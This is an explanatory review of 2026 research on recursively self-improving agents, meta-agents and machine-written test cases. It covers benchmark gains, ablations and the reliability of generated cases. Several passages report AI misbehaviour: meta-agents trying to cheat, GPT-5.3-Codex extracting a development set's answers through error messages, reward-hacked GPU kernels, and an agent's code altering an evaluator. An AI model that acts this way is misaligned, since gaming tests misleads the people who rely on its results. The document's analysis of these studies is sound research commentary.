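| Benchmark | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 68.3 | 73.3 | 78.3 |
| Polyglot | 50.8 | 77.9 | 93.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro, with the Polyglot agent | 16.7 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, with the Polyglot agent | 41.7 | 43.3 | 55.0 |

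The last two rows are more convincing because they test the agents on new benchmarks, while the loop used the tasks in the first two rows to improve the agents. Each run was limited to 24 edits and 200 evaluations. An evaluation is one version attempting one task, so each version got about eight. The Mendel runs still took 96 hours on SWE-bench Verified and 40 hours on Polyglot, on a machine with eight H100 processors. The Huxley runs took about as long.

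The two systems differ by only three tasks on SWE-bench Verified, and Liu and colleagues say that cost limited the number of independent runs. The experiments that removed one kind of edit are also hard to interpret. The Polyglot score was 79.7% without reaction-norm mutations and 74.6% without hybridization. The second score is lower than the 77.9% of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses neither kind of edit. The two kinds may help only in combination, or the scores may differ by chance from run to run.

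The program can give extra weight to tasks that some version has already failed, so that different branches attempt the same tasks and are easier to compare. The published settings effectively turn this feature off by setting the weight to 1, the same as for every other task.

### Can current models build agents without a prescribed method?

In each of these systems, researchers designed the search procedure. In June 2026, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Meta-Agent Challenge*, tested what a coding agent does when it has to organise the whole process itself. They gave it:

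- a sandbox, which is an isolated computer environment where it can write and run programs;
- a set of development tasks, and a service that runs its agent on them and reports which ones it got right;
- a fixed model for its agent to use, with a limited budget;
- a deadline of 12 hours for mathematics, science and competitive programming, or 24 hours for software repair and command-line work.

The meta-agent must produce a Python file, agent.py, with a function that takes in tasks and returns answers. Once time is up, a separate program runs that file on hidden test tasks and grades the answers against reference solutions or program tests. The hidden tasks and all the correct answers stay in a second container that the meta-agent cannot read. Lu and colleagues ran each combination of meta-agent and subject three times:

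| Subject | Human-built baseline (%) | Best meta-agent (%) | Meta-agents above the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME mathematics | 73.3 | 78.3 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 2 of 7 |
| Graduate science | 59.7 | 57.2 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0 of 7 |
| Competitive programming | 55.5 | 55.7 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 1 of 7 |
| SWE-bench | 63.7 | 60.9 (Claude Opus 4.7) | 0 of 9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 32.6 | 39.3 (Claude Opus 4.7) | 2 of 9 |

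Only 5 of the 39 combinations beat the human-built baseline, two of them by about one percentage point or less. Some baselines are harder to beat than others. For SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, they are well-developed agent frameworks, and the table uses the stronger of two. For the other subjects, Lu and colleagues describe the baseline as a minimal agent with standard prompts. Most meta-agents worked on these subjects for up to 12 hours and produced an agent that did worse than the minimal one.

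This looks much less impressive than the gains from the self-editing systems, partly because the Darwin Gödel Machine had to improve on a deliberately basic agent, while the meta-agents on SWE-bench had to beat one that people had already worked hard to improve. The results from the two lines of research agree more closely on Terminal-Bench, where Lee and colleagues found a harness that beat every other reported agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the model the meta-agents had to use in the challenge.

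Results also varied widely between runs. Claude Opus 4.6 produced SWE-bench agents that scored 60.0%, 51.2% and 21.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's science agents scored 56.5% and 58.5% in the first two runs and 0% in the third. Several zero scores came from agents that did not save partial answers, so they submitted nothing when they ran out of time. A developer could reduce this risk by running the meta-agent several times and keeping the agent that does best on the development tasks, at several times the cost.

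The best agents were fairly simple. In mathematics and science, they sampled several answers and took a majority vote. The best SWE-bench agent, which scored 65.2%, searched the code for names mentioned in the bug report before its first model call, refused to edit test files and checked its changes for syntax errors before finishing. Meta-agents that used more of their time and waited longer between evaluations tended to do better. The number of evaluations made little difference.

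Some meta-agents tried to cheat. An auditing agent flagged five runs, but none of them gained a higher test score. While Lu and colleagues were building the benchmark, GPT-5.3-Codex used error messages to extract all 591 questions and answers in the science development set.

The newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in the challenge were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, which are older than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Their age could matter, because a single version update raised scores considerably within the challenge. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 44.3% on SWE-bench and 26.2% on Terminal-Bench, while Opus 4.7 averaged 60.9% and 39.3%.

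## Does an improved agent become better at improving agents?

A coding agent that has edited its own code for 50 rounds may fix twice as many bugs as it did at the start. This doesn't show that it has become better at improving agents, because a meta-agent that never changes can also raise a task agent's score round after round. The direct way to test this is to put the old and new versions in the meta-agent's role and compare how well they improve agents.

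### The test

Suppose the refund shop's meta-agent has rewritten itself ten times. The shop gives the first and tenth versions each a copy of the original refund agent to improve. Both versions run on the same model, use the same test cases and may make 20 edits. The original agent passes 60% of held-out requests. If the first version raises this to 70% and the tenth to 80%, and the difference persists over several repeats, then the tenth version is better at improving refund agents.

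Without these conditions, the result could have a simpler explanation. If the tenth version ran on a newer model, the improvement could come from the model. If it could make more edits, it would have more chances to find one that works or to get a lucky score. If it started from the latest refund agent, its result would include improvements that earlier versions had already made.

Passing the test once would not mean that progress accelerates. For example, the tenth version could be better than the first while the twentieth is no better than the tenth.

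During an ordinary run, the Huxley-Gödel Machine tries to estimate each version's ability to improve by scoring it on the results of its whole family. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) calls this quantity clade-level meta-productivity and cites a proof that, under certain assumptions, a program that knew its true value could simulate Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. A real loop has only an estimate, and a family's pass rate also depends on how good its first member was at the tasks. A controlled comparison separates that initial skill from the ability to improve.

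### AIDE² and its two loops

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, made such a comparison after a long run of ordinary improvement. Their system, AIDE², was built at Weco AI, a company that builds research agents, and improves an agent that itself improves programs. For example, the agent might receive a script that trains a model and edit it repeatedly to raise the model's accuracy. An agent that gets better at this work could plausibly become a better meta-agent too.

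In the inner loop, the task agent works on a fixed set of problems in machine learning, competitive programming and the design of agent harnesses. Each problem has a dollar budget for model calls and running programs. The agent sees a public score for each program it tries and submits one program at the end. The evaluator scores that program on private data that the agent never sees. The task agent's grade is its average private score over all problems and several runs of each.

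In the outer loop, a meta-agent reads the earlier task agents and their grades, then rewrites the best one so far. The acceptance rule keeps the rewrite only if it gets a higher grade.

A program with a higher public score can have a lower private score. For example, a task agent tuning a spam filter might submit a program that fits quirks of the public examples and does worse on private ones. Over three runs of the outer loop, about a quarter of the graded rewrites that the loop rejected had beaten the current best agent on the public score. The loop could have accepted them if it had selected on that score.

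However, the private data are hidden only from the task agent. The meta-agent reads the grades and the outer loop uses them for selection, so the private data are part of the search set.

### Seven improvements in eight days

The main run lasted eight days and produced 99 rewrites of AIDE₀, a simplified version of an earlier Weco agent. The loop accepted seven of them, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which its staff had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same problems. The task agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap Google model, and the meta-agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7.

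AIDE₀ always built on its highest-scoring program, and it put its whole history into every prompt for a new or improved program. The final agent, AIDE₈₅ (from rewrite 85), switches among five drafting strategies, such as conservative changes and aggressive rewrites. Every five steps, it tries a different strategy on the best program so far. It also replaces the full history with a short summary. On two of the four later benchmarks, this made its prompts about one-fiftieth as long as AIDE₀'s by the end of a run. Shorter prompts cost less, so the same budget can pay for more attempts.

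Not all of the new code was useful. AIDE₈₅ has a rule meant to stop it from submitting a program that scored well by luck, but when the researchers replayed the rule over later runs, it never changed the agent's choice.

AIDE₈₅ also contains a patch that affects the evaluator. One problem's scoring script failed every test case if a single case crashed, and the patch prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the loop repaired the fault instead of exploiting it. It is still a concern that the task agent's code could change how the evaluator behaved. The patch may have raised AIDE₈₅'s grade without making it any better at improving programs.

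The researchers then tested four agents on benchmarks that had played no part in the run. AIDE₄₇ is the fifth of the seven accepted versions, and higher scores are better:

| Benchmark | AIDE₀ | AIDE₄₇ | AIDE₈₅ | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench, programming contests | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench, machine-learning competitions | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
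| FML-Bench, machine-learning research (%) | 15.0 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| WeatherBench 2, weather forecasting | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

AIDE₈₅ scored better than AIDE₀ in all four rows, which is good evidence that the rewrites did more than fit the search set. Its advantage over the human-built agent is less consistent. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, the differences are about as large as the uncertainty in the scores, or smaller. On ALE-Bench, the human-built agent scored slightly below AIDE₀, so it was not a demanding baseline there. The weather result comes from one task with three runs per agent. Both rewritten agents found nearly the same solution every time, while the human-built agent came close at most once.

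The gains also appeared with models other than Gemini 3 Flash: Gemini 3.1 Pro in the weather test and GPT-5.4 on FML-Bench. But with a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, AIDE₀ and AIDE₈₅ scored about the same on MLE-Bench.

The benchmark results above all come from a single run, which accepted seven rewrites. Two other complete runs accepted only two and four. The seven accepted rewrites raised the grade by about 0.011 each on average, while the researchers treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as noise. Some of the seven could therefore be false acceptances, even though together they helped. Weco also has a commercial interest in the result, and it built both the improved agent and the main baseline.

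### Why reward hacking fell

Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking by having the agent write GPU kernels, a kind of task the loop had never used. These small programs carry out a neural network's calculations on a graphics processor. The agent saw its kernel's speedup over the original code when run in isolation. The researchers then used the kernel to train a complete model and measured the speedup there.

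A kernel counted as reward hacking if it ran more than 2% faster in isolation but crashed during training or kept less than half of its speedup there. For example, a kernel that is 40% faster in isolation but only 10% faster during training would count.

AIDE₀ did this in 55% of cases, AIDE₄₇ in 39% and AIDE₈₅ in 32%, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. There were 38 cases, each pairing a kernel with a model, so the number fell from about 21 to 12. The final agent's lead over the human-built one is only about three cases.

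The grade did not measure reward hacking directly, but it favoured programs that worked on private data as well as on the public score. In every prompt for writing code, AIDE₈₅ also tells the model that private data will decide the final score. Either could explain the fall, but the researchers did not identify which rewrites caused it.

The measure detects a gap between two speeds rather than an attempt to cheat, so it also counts kernels written in good faith that happen to suit only the isolated test. It never counts a kernel that is no faster in isolation, so an agent could lower its rate by writing more kernels that fail to speed anything up. The rate would be more informative if reported with the number of kernels that made training faster.

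### The ignition test

Weco's human-built agent was the meta-agent throughout the main run. Srikanth and colleagues call the run recursive because each accepted agent becomes the code the next round edits. But none of the seven rewrites changed the agent doing the editing, so under the narrower definition the run was a loop with a fixed meta-agent.

The researchers tested the recursive claim separately, in what they call the ignition test. Six new runs of 50 steps each started with AIDE₄₇ as the task agent. The meta-agent was the human-built agent in three runs and AIDE₄₇ in the other three. The average final grade was 0.782 with the human-built agent and 0.780 with AIDE₄₇. The runs with AIDE₄₇ as the meta-agent got close to their final grade after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the others, but the researchers consider three runs per side too few to conclude anything from this. They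 write that more runs would be prohibitively expensive.

The main run had also continued from AIDE₄₇ with the human-built meta-agent and finished at 0.778. If agents can't score much above 0.78 on these problems, the final grade would not have revealed a better meta-agent's advantage.

A comparison with AIDE₀ as the meta-agent would also help. The ignition test compares AIDE₄₇ with the human-built agent it might replace. That comparison matters in practice for Weco, but it doesn't measure whether AIDE₄₇ is better at improving agents than AIDE₀ was. If AIDE₀ did much worse in the role, the loop would have raised an agent's ability to improve agents to roughly the human-built level. That would be an important result even if AIDE₄₇ didn't outperform the human-built agent.

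### Hyperagents and the editable meta-agent

AIDE² could not change its meta-agent during the main run. The Darwin Gödel Machine's coding agent edits itself, but a fixed, hand-written step still uses the test logs to determine what kind of improvement the agent should make. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Hyperagents* (2026) that this design works because coding skill helps with both the tasks and the self-editing. If the tasks were writing poems, an agent could get much better at them without getting any better at changing its own code.

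Their solution is to put the task agent and the meta-agent in one program, called a hyperagent, and let the meta-agent rewrite all of it, including itself. In the first version, the task agent makes only a single model call, and the meta-agent gets little more than an instruction to "modify any part of the codebase", the results of earlier versions and the number of rounds left. The loop keeps an archive of versions and picks parents much as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. In the main experiments, the meta-agent cannot edit the evaluator, the tasks, the underlying model, the budget or the rule for picking parents.

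The researchers ran the loop for 100 rounds on two jobs at once. One was predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and the other was designing reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated robot's performance during training. Over five runs, the median held-out score rose from 0.0 to 0.710 on paper review and from 0.060 to 0.372 on robotics. When the first meta-agent made every edit, the scores reached only 0.0 and 0.213. The Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0.590 and 0.348 after the researchers rewrote its fixed step by hand to suit the two jobs, and the hyperagents' lead over this version was not statistically significant.

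The edited meta-agents had given themselves score tracking across versions and a memory for conclusions and plans. In one entry, a meta-agent noted that version 55 was the most accurate at reviewing papers but rejected too many, while version 64 was better balanced, and proposed combining the two. In a later entry, a meta-agent recorded that a correction had gone too far, because the reviewing agent was now accepting 94% of papers.

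Zhang and colleagues then tested whether these habits would help on an unfamiliar job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They took a hyperagent from each earlier run, froze its meta-agent and let it produce new task agents for 50 rounds. Their measure, imp@50, is the best new task agent's test score minus the starting agent's score. To find out which half of the hyperagent mattered, they also transferred each half separately:

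| Transferred from the earlier runs | Median gain after 50 rounds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Meta-agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

The third row is very close to the test described at the start, because it uses the same task agent, model and number of rounds as the first row and only the meta-agent differs. The edited meta-agent was clearly better than its predecessor on a job it had never worked on. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing when the researchers transferred them in the same way.

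The size of the gain is misleading, though. The starting task agent scored zero because it did not give its grades in the required format, and in most runs the first meta-agent failed to fix this in 50 rounds. Once a meta-agent fixes the format, the score can jump to whatever the underlying model can already achieve. The experiment shows that the edited meta-agent was much better than a very weak one at getting a new agent working. It provides less evidence about whether the edited meta-agent could improve an agent that already works well.

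Two further experiments suggest that such gains are smaller. In one, the researchers let the meta-agents keep editing themselves for 200 rounds. Hyperagents from the earlier runs reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The early lead had mostly disappeared, perhaps because the new hyperagents learned the same habits within 200 rounds. In the other, a transferred meta-agent started from ProofAutoGrader, a hand-built grader, and raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. Another meta-agent might have found the same improvement, so this result doesn't show how much the earlier runs helped. Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

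*MetaShare* (2026), which proposes a competing system, criticises how hyperagents learn from failure. The archive scores each agent as a whole, so a low score does not show which of the agent's changes caused it. An agent's memory may record a bad change, but other branches do not receive that memory and can repeat the mistake. MetaShare instead records individual changes, such as adding a retry after malformed output, and the measured effect of each.

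### Two speeds of change in MetaSkill-Evolve

Designers of a loop that edits its own meta-agent have to choose how often it does so. The result of one edit to the task agent is weak evidence about the meta-agent that made it, because a good meta-agent can still make a bad edit. *MetaSkill-Evolve* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) therefore updates the task agent more often than the meta-agent.

Each branch of the search has a *task skill*, a file of instructions for the work, and a *meta-skill*, five files of instructions for improving the task skill. These files cover how to diagnose a failure, which lessons to borrow from other branches, how many edits to try, what to propose and how to write the edit. In every round, the fast loop takes the worst failure from a batch of training cases, follows the five files to produce new versions of the task skill and tests them on validation cases. A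 new version can become a parent only if it scores higher than its parent.

The slow loop runs once every few rounds. It gathers the recent diagnoses and score changes into a report written to look like a failed task. It then repairs the meta-skill with the same five steps used to repair the task skill, so the meta-skill guides its own revision.

When choosing which branch to extend, the program considers the task skill's score, *U*, and the average improvement of its children, *P*. This resembles the Huxley-Gödel Machine's use of family results, except that *P* measures how much the children improve on their parent, not how often they pass. If skill A scores 70% and its children also average 70%, its *P* is zero, while if skill B scores 62% and its children average 66%, its *P* is 4 points. The full formula is η₁*U* + η₂*P* + η₃*N*, where *N* is 1/(1 + the number of times the program has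 chosen the branch) and the η values are weights. With a large enough weight on *P*, the program would extend B next.

Wang and colleagues ran every part of the system on the same open model, Gemma-4 31B, and compared it with a version whose meta-skill stayed fixed:

| Benchmark | Gain from editing task skills, meta-skill fixed | Further gain with an evolving meta-skill |
|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA, questions about documents | 17.16 | 6.38 |
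| SealQA, questions that need web search | 8.04 | 8.05 |
| ALFWorld, simulated household tasks | 0.00 | 1.92 |

The gains are in percentage points of held-out accuracy, and those in the first column are measured against the model with no skill file. On OfficeQA, most of the improvement came without any change to the meta-skill. On SealQA, the evolving meta-skill doubled the improvement. On ALFWorld, the model had little room to improve because it was already close to the maximum score.

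This is useful evidence for editing the meta-agent, but it compares the results of whole runs. Changing the instructions every few rounds might help just by making the edits more varied, even if the later instructions are no better than the first. The researchers could test this by applying the first and last meta-skills to the same original task skill and comparing the results.

### Carrying forward skills or weights

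A meta-agent can also improve by keeping notes on what has worked. In *RSIFlow* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the meta-agent runs on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose weights never change, and improves much smaller task agents. In each round, it chooses whether to retrain the task agent's model, edit its harness or have it revise its answers. It then compares runs from before and after the change and writes down improvement skills, such as when to try a certain kind of harness edit, with the evidence for and against each.

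In five rounds with a small Qwen model, turning off these updates to the meta-agent lowered the average score from 51.21 to 45.47. Scores fell by 10.56 points on coding, 3.93 on tool use and 2.74 on search questions. The task agent never becomes the meta-agent, so this result shows that a strong outside improver benefits from experience, not that an agent can improve its own successor.

The loop can also retrain the model that plays both roles. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026), Lee, Xu and colleagues at Sakana AI and UC Berkeley built such a system, called MASS. One model, Qwen3.6-27B, does research tasks, judges the results and writes workflows, which are instructions for dividing a task among several copies of itself. MASS searches for good workflows, then trains the model on successful runs, with the workflow removed from the main prompt. The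 retrained model does all three jobs in the next cycle.

To test the retrained model as a meta-agent, the researchers had the original model carry out workflows written by both versions, so that only the workflow writer differed. Two outside judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, preferred the results of the retrained model's workflows in 64% of comparisons, even though MASS had trained the model only on doing tasks, not on writing workflows. The retrained model also agreed with the outside judges more often, 91% of the time after one cycle and 93% after two, up from 73%. In a separate experiment, replacing the judge with a stronger model helped less than replacing both the judge and the workflow writer, so Lee and colleagues think that workflow writing is the main limit on the loop's speed.

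However, eight of the 12 tasks in the workflow test had also supplied training data, so the model may have partly learned what works on those tasks. On the three tasks that MASS kept out of training, the outside judges preferred the first retrained model's results to the original's only 53.9% of the time. The second retrained model beat the first in 60.8% of comparisons. The second gain was larger, as one would expect if the model were becoming better at improving itself, but three tasks and two cycles are too few to establish a trend.

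## Can agents write the test cases that the loop relies on?

Most of the experiments so far took their test cases from human-written benchmarks. A shop has no ready-made benchmark for its own refund agent, and writing hundreds of cases by hand is slow. In the opening example, the meta-agent wrote the cases. How well this works depends on which part of each case the meta-agent has to invent.

### The parts of a test case

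| Part | Refund example | Where a model can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | The customer bought three items and has sent one back | The shop's database, or invented records in the same format |
| User request | She asks for a refund on the whole order | Real messages, or a guess based on what the tools can do |
| Tool responses | The lookup tool lists three items and one return | A copy of the real system, or a model that imitates it |
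| Pass condition | The agent refunds one item and explains why | The refund policy, and knowledge of what the shop and its customers want |

A tool specification lists each tool's name, purpose and inputs. A model can tell from the refund tool's entry that a refund needs an order number and an amount. That is enough to write a plausible request and response, but not to decide whether a customer who returned one item should get all her money back, because that rule is in the refund policy. Some requirements aren't written down anywhere. For example, few policies would include a rule against mentioning a returned gift to the person it was bought for.

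A test case's pass condition can have several parts. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) requires an expected sequence of tool calls and a final answer that meets set criteria, so an agent can fail through either its tool calls or its answer.

### Cases from a tool specification alone

*Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) tested how well a model can write test cases from the specification alone. The program, built at Apple, never runs a real tool. It has a model describe what each tool is for, write a user request and the tool calls the request should lead to, and invent the tools' responses. If the task is long enough, the model also splits it into a conversation.

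Agents generated 337 scenarios for seven sets of tools, including Slack, Git and the Redis database. In six of the sets, which had up to 56 tools each, every tool appeared in at least one scenario. The largest set, for a drawing program, had 64 tools, and only 36 of them appeared in any scenario.

The expected tool calls were usually sensible, and a judge gave them an average score of 0.911 out of 1. The values passed to the tools were weaker, receiving full marks in only 42% of the judge's records. For example, a Redis scenario might imply that some data should expire, but the expected call left out the expiry time. An agent that correctly set the expiry time could then lose marks. In three Git scenarios, the expected calls included real Git commands that were not among the tools provided.

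Covering every tool is also a weak form of coverage, because the shop could have 50 cases that all call the refund tool and none about a late return. Only language models checked the quality of the scenarios, and Karumuri and colleagues leave a comparison with human judgments to future work. A second judge model from another company gave almost the same average score for tool calls but scored the conversations much lower for coherence.

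### EDGEGEN: cases from a policy and a database

Researchers at SAP gave their generator more to work with. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *EDGEGEN*, start from the agent's tools, its written policy and a database, and build requests that tempt the agent to break the policy:

1. A model extracts rules from the policy, and the program uses the five most important.
2. The program picks a plausible sequence of tools and a combination of rules for the request to challenge. Five rules give at most 2⁵ = 32 combinations, including the empty one, which produces an ordinary request. A model removes combinations that contradict each other.
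3. An agent searches the database for records that fit the scenario.
4. A model writes the user's request and a list of assertions, which are statements that must be true of a correct run.
5. The program checks that the database supports the facts in the case and that the correct response is possible. If either check fails, it starts again.

In one airline case, a customer claims that her flight has already left or was badly disrupted, and asks to cancel and rebook. The database lists the flight as available. To pass, the agent must look up the flight's status rather than act on her claim. Generating an airline case took about 22,600 tokens and two and a half minutes.

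Abichandani and colleagues then used these cases in a variant of Meta-Harness whose meta-agent proposed three new harnesses per round. One run learned from ten EDGEGEN cases and another from ten human-written cases. The test was ten held-out, human-written tasks from the airline part of τ²-bench, the benchmark that also includes the retail tasks used to test Recuris. The agent attempted each task eight times, and its average progress, from 0 to 1, was:

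| Harness | Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.430 | 0.713 |
| Optimized on human-written cases | 0.508 | 0.831 |
| Optimized on EDGEGEN cases | 0.561 | 0.798 |

The EDGEGEN cases worked better for the small model and slightly worse for GPT-5.4. With only ten test tasks, either difference could be due to chance. The comparison also slightly favours EDGEGEN, because both runs chose their final harness by its score on eight EDGEGEN cases. Still, both kinds of case led to harnesses that scored well above the original.

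For the small model, the human-written cases led to a prompt in the form of a 36-line checklist, with rules for particular situations such as how to find the gift card with the smallest balance. The EDGEGEN cases led to a prompt with four general steps: look up the customer and the booking, check the policy and get confirmation before changing anything, verify claims about disruption, and read the tool descriptions for the correct formats. Four of the ten EDGEGEN cases required the agent to deny compensation, and three required it to check a customer's claim. None of the human-written training cases required either.

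Abichandani and colleagues expect the agent to handle unusual requests better with the shorter prompt. Their test provides little evidence about this, because most of the benchmark's human-written tasks are ordinary requests that the agent should grant.

### More cases, a higher score and no better agent

A separate experiment varied the number of EDGEGEN cases that guided the rewriting. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, an older model, and the researchers tested it on 21 human-written tasks:

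| EDGEGEN cases used for rewriting | Score on EDGEGEN validation cases | Score on human-written test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (original harness) | 0.346 | 0.511 |
| 10 | 0.539 | 0.513 |
| 30 | 0.614 | 0.460 |
| 60 | 0.648 | 0.463 |

With 60 cases, the agent's score nearly doubled on the generated cases, but on the human-written tasks it did slightly worse than the original and used more than twice as many tokens. Developers who looked only at the generated cases would have missed both problems. Part of the rise in the middle column comes from selection, since the loop chose the harness that did best on those validation cases. The rest may be real improvement on the kind of request EDGEGEN writes that didn't carry over to requests written by people.

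The generated cases also contain errors. People inspected ten airline runs that had received full marks and found that only six were correct. Two of the others had passed because of loose assertions, one because of a mistake by the judge, and one because the case left out necessary details. On ToolSandbox, a benchmark of tasks on a simulated phone, four of ten such runs were correct. Failing scores were somewhat more reliable. The agent was at fault in 10 of 15 failed airline runs and 9 of 12 on ToolSandbox, and in most of the rest the task was invalid. These samples are small, but they suggest that a loop using such cases would often reward bad behaviour and sometimes try to fix an agent that had done nothing wrong.

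Some errors in test cases come from the rules the model draws from the policy. People found 32 rules in the airline policy, and the model's full list covered 28 of them. About a tenth of the entries on that list were wrong. One forbade passengers from taking more than their free baggage allowance, although the policy lets them buy extra bags for $50 each. A test case built on this rule would fail an agent for correctly selling a bag. Checking the case against the database would not catch the error, because the passenger and the booking would both be real.

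### Making cases harder until a model fails

EDGEGEN can only test requirements that appear in a policy. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, wanted cases about things that users expect but don't mention. Unlike Agent Seer, which writes a scenario without trying it on an agent, their system uses the agent's attempts to revise the case:

1. In the plan step, a model writes a scenario with a simple request and a hidden complication.
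2. In the attempt step, a strong model tries to complete it.
3. In the refine step, if the attempt passed, the first model reads the trace and makes a small change intended to cause a failure.

The loop repeats the last two steps until the attempt fails or it reaches a limit. The scenarios take place on an iPhone simulated by another language model, which follows a written description of the phone's apps and settings.

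In one scenario, a user wants to share a colleague's AirPods so that they can each listen to a podcast with one earbud. Besides connecting the AirPods, the agent has to switch on mono audio, so that each earbud plays the full sound, and centre a left–right balance setting that favours one side. Across 11 models, agents turned on mono audio in 89% of attempts, but also centred the balance in only 11%.

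This test is clever but debatable, because the balance control is an accessibility setting and a user who hears better with one ear may have moved it on purpose. An agent that fails the test may have overlooked the problem or had a reason to leave the setting alone.

Selecting for difficulty raises the share of test cases that are faulty. Suppose a meta-agent writes 100 cases, of which 10 have a wrong or ambiguous pass condition. The task agent fails 18 of the 90 sound cases and 9 of the 10 faulty ones. If the loop keeps only these 27 failures, a third of its cases are faulty, up from a tenth. Rewriting cases until they cause a failure could make this worse, because an easy way to make an agent fail is to ask for something it cannot know.

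Sirdeshmukh and Wetter screened each scenario in two ways. After an author had revised it, two independent experts both had to agree that an agent could discover the hidden requirement, that ordinary users would share the expectation, and that the pass conditions were objective. At least one leading model also had to score 70% or less on the scenario while another passed it completely. The final set had 205 scenarios, and the best of 16 models, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 48.3% of them.

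Requiring one model to pass removes impossible cases, but not ambiguous ones, since one model may happen to guess what the author had in mind. At least one doubtful scenario seems to have passed both safeguards. In it, a phone in Kenya is set to Swahili, which its live captions don't support, and the agent is supposed to choose British English. The researchers admit that an agent may not easily find out what it needs to know to do this. They don't say how many drafts the experts rejected in review, so it is unclear how bad the cases would be without human help.

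Naik and colleagues also required two people to approve every case, and gave these reviewers traces from three strong agents to read with it. Seeing several agents fail in the same way can help a reviewer notice that the case itself is faulty. The researchers removed cases with more than one equally good sequence of actions, because these made the scoring inconsistent. The scores became more reliable, but the benchmark no longer included a common kind of request. For example, if the refund policy lets a customer choose between a replacement and her money back, an agent might reasonably start by checking the stock or by asking which she prefers.

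Harder test cases don't always improve an agent more. Abichandani and colleagues retrained a small Qwen model on successful runs of EDGEGEN cases. Its average best score in eight attempts rose from 0.35 to 0.67 when each case challenged one rule, but fell to 0.24 with two rules per case and was 0.38 with three. A stronger model's score changed little in any condition.

### Tests that coding agents write for themselves

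Coding agents often write tests to check a fix before submitting it. These tests are temporary and don't determine which version of an agent is kept, but they provide a large sample of how models write their own checks.

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) first compared six models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Models that wrote more tests did not tend to solve more tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the tasks and created test files in 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and created test files in 97.6%.

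Such a comparison can't separate the effect of testing from other differences between the models. The researchers therefore ran four of the models again on the same tasks with a changed prompt. They asked two models that had room to write more tests to create at least one new test file, and told two frequent test writers not to create any:

| Model | Changed prompt | Tasks solved, original prompt | Tasks solved, changed prompt | Change in input tokens |
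|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in tasks solved was statistically significant, and neither was Gemini's change in tokens. But this does not prove that the tests were useless. For Kimi, the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so the tests could have helped it solve meaningfully more tasks. The agents could also still run each project's existing human-written tests. The clearest result for a developer is that Kimi used about half as many input tokens without new test files.

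GPT-5.2 solved the same number of tasks with both prompts, but not all the same ones. With the new prompt, it solved 27 tasks that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved. Among the tasks where DeepSeek stopped writing tests, it lost 49 and gained 28, though it made up some of the difference on other tasks. The tests may therefore have helped DeepSeek, but each prompt had only one run per task, so much of the change in both models' results could be due to chance.

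The files may have had little effect because many of them barely test anything. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 statements per task that print a value and only 5 that check one, and the other models analysed showed the same imbalance. Printing a value can help an agent understand a program, but someone still has to know whether the value is right, so a loop that automatically compares agents needs the checks.

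### When the tests and the agent miss the same requirement

Suppose the shop's policy says that refunds must go back to the original payment card. The same model writes the agent's prompt and the tests, and it leaves this rule out of both. The agent then refunds customers in store credit but passes all 50 tests, because they check only the amount. Fifty more tests from the same model would probably not reveal the mistake.

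The size of this problem depends on how often the agent and the tests miss the same rule. If a policy has 50 rules, and the agent and the tests each miss 5 of them independently, they will both miss an average of 0.5 rules (50 × 0.1 × 0.1). If one model writes both and overlooks the same 5 rules each time, all 5 errors stay hidden. Using a different model to write the tests may reduce the overlap, but models trained on similar text could still overlook some of the same rules.

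None of these studies measures how often the test writer and the agent miss the same requirements. The comparison of EDGEGEN's extracted rules with a human list comes closest. It shows which requirements the test writer could have missed, but not whether an agent built on the same model would miss them too. Karumuri and colleagues used a second model to judge their scenarios, but two judges can agree and still both miss a requirement.

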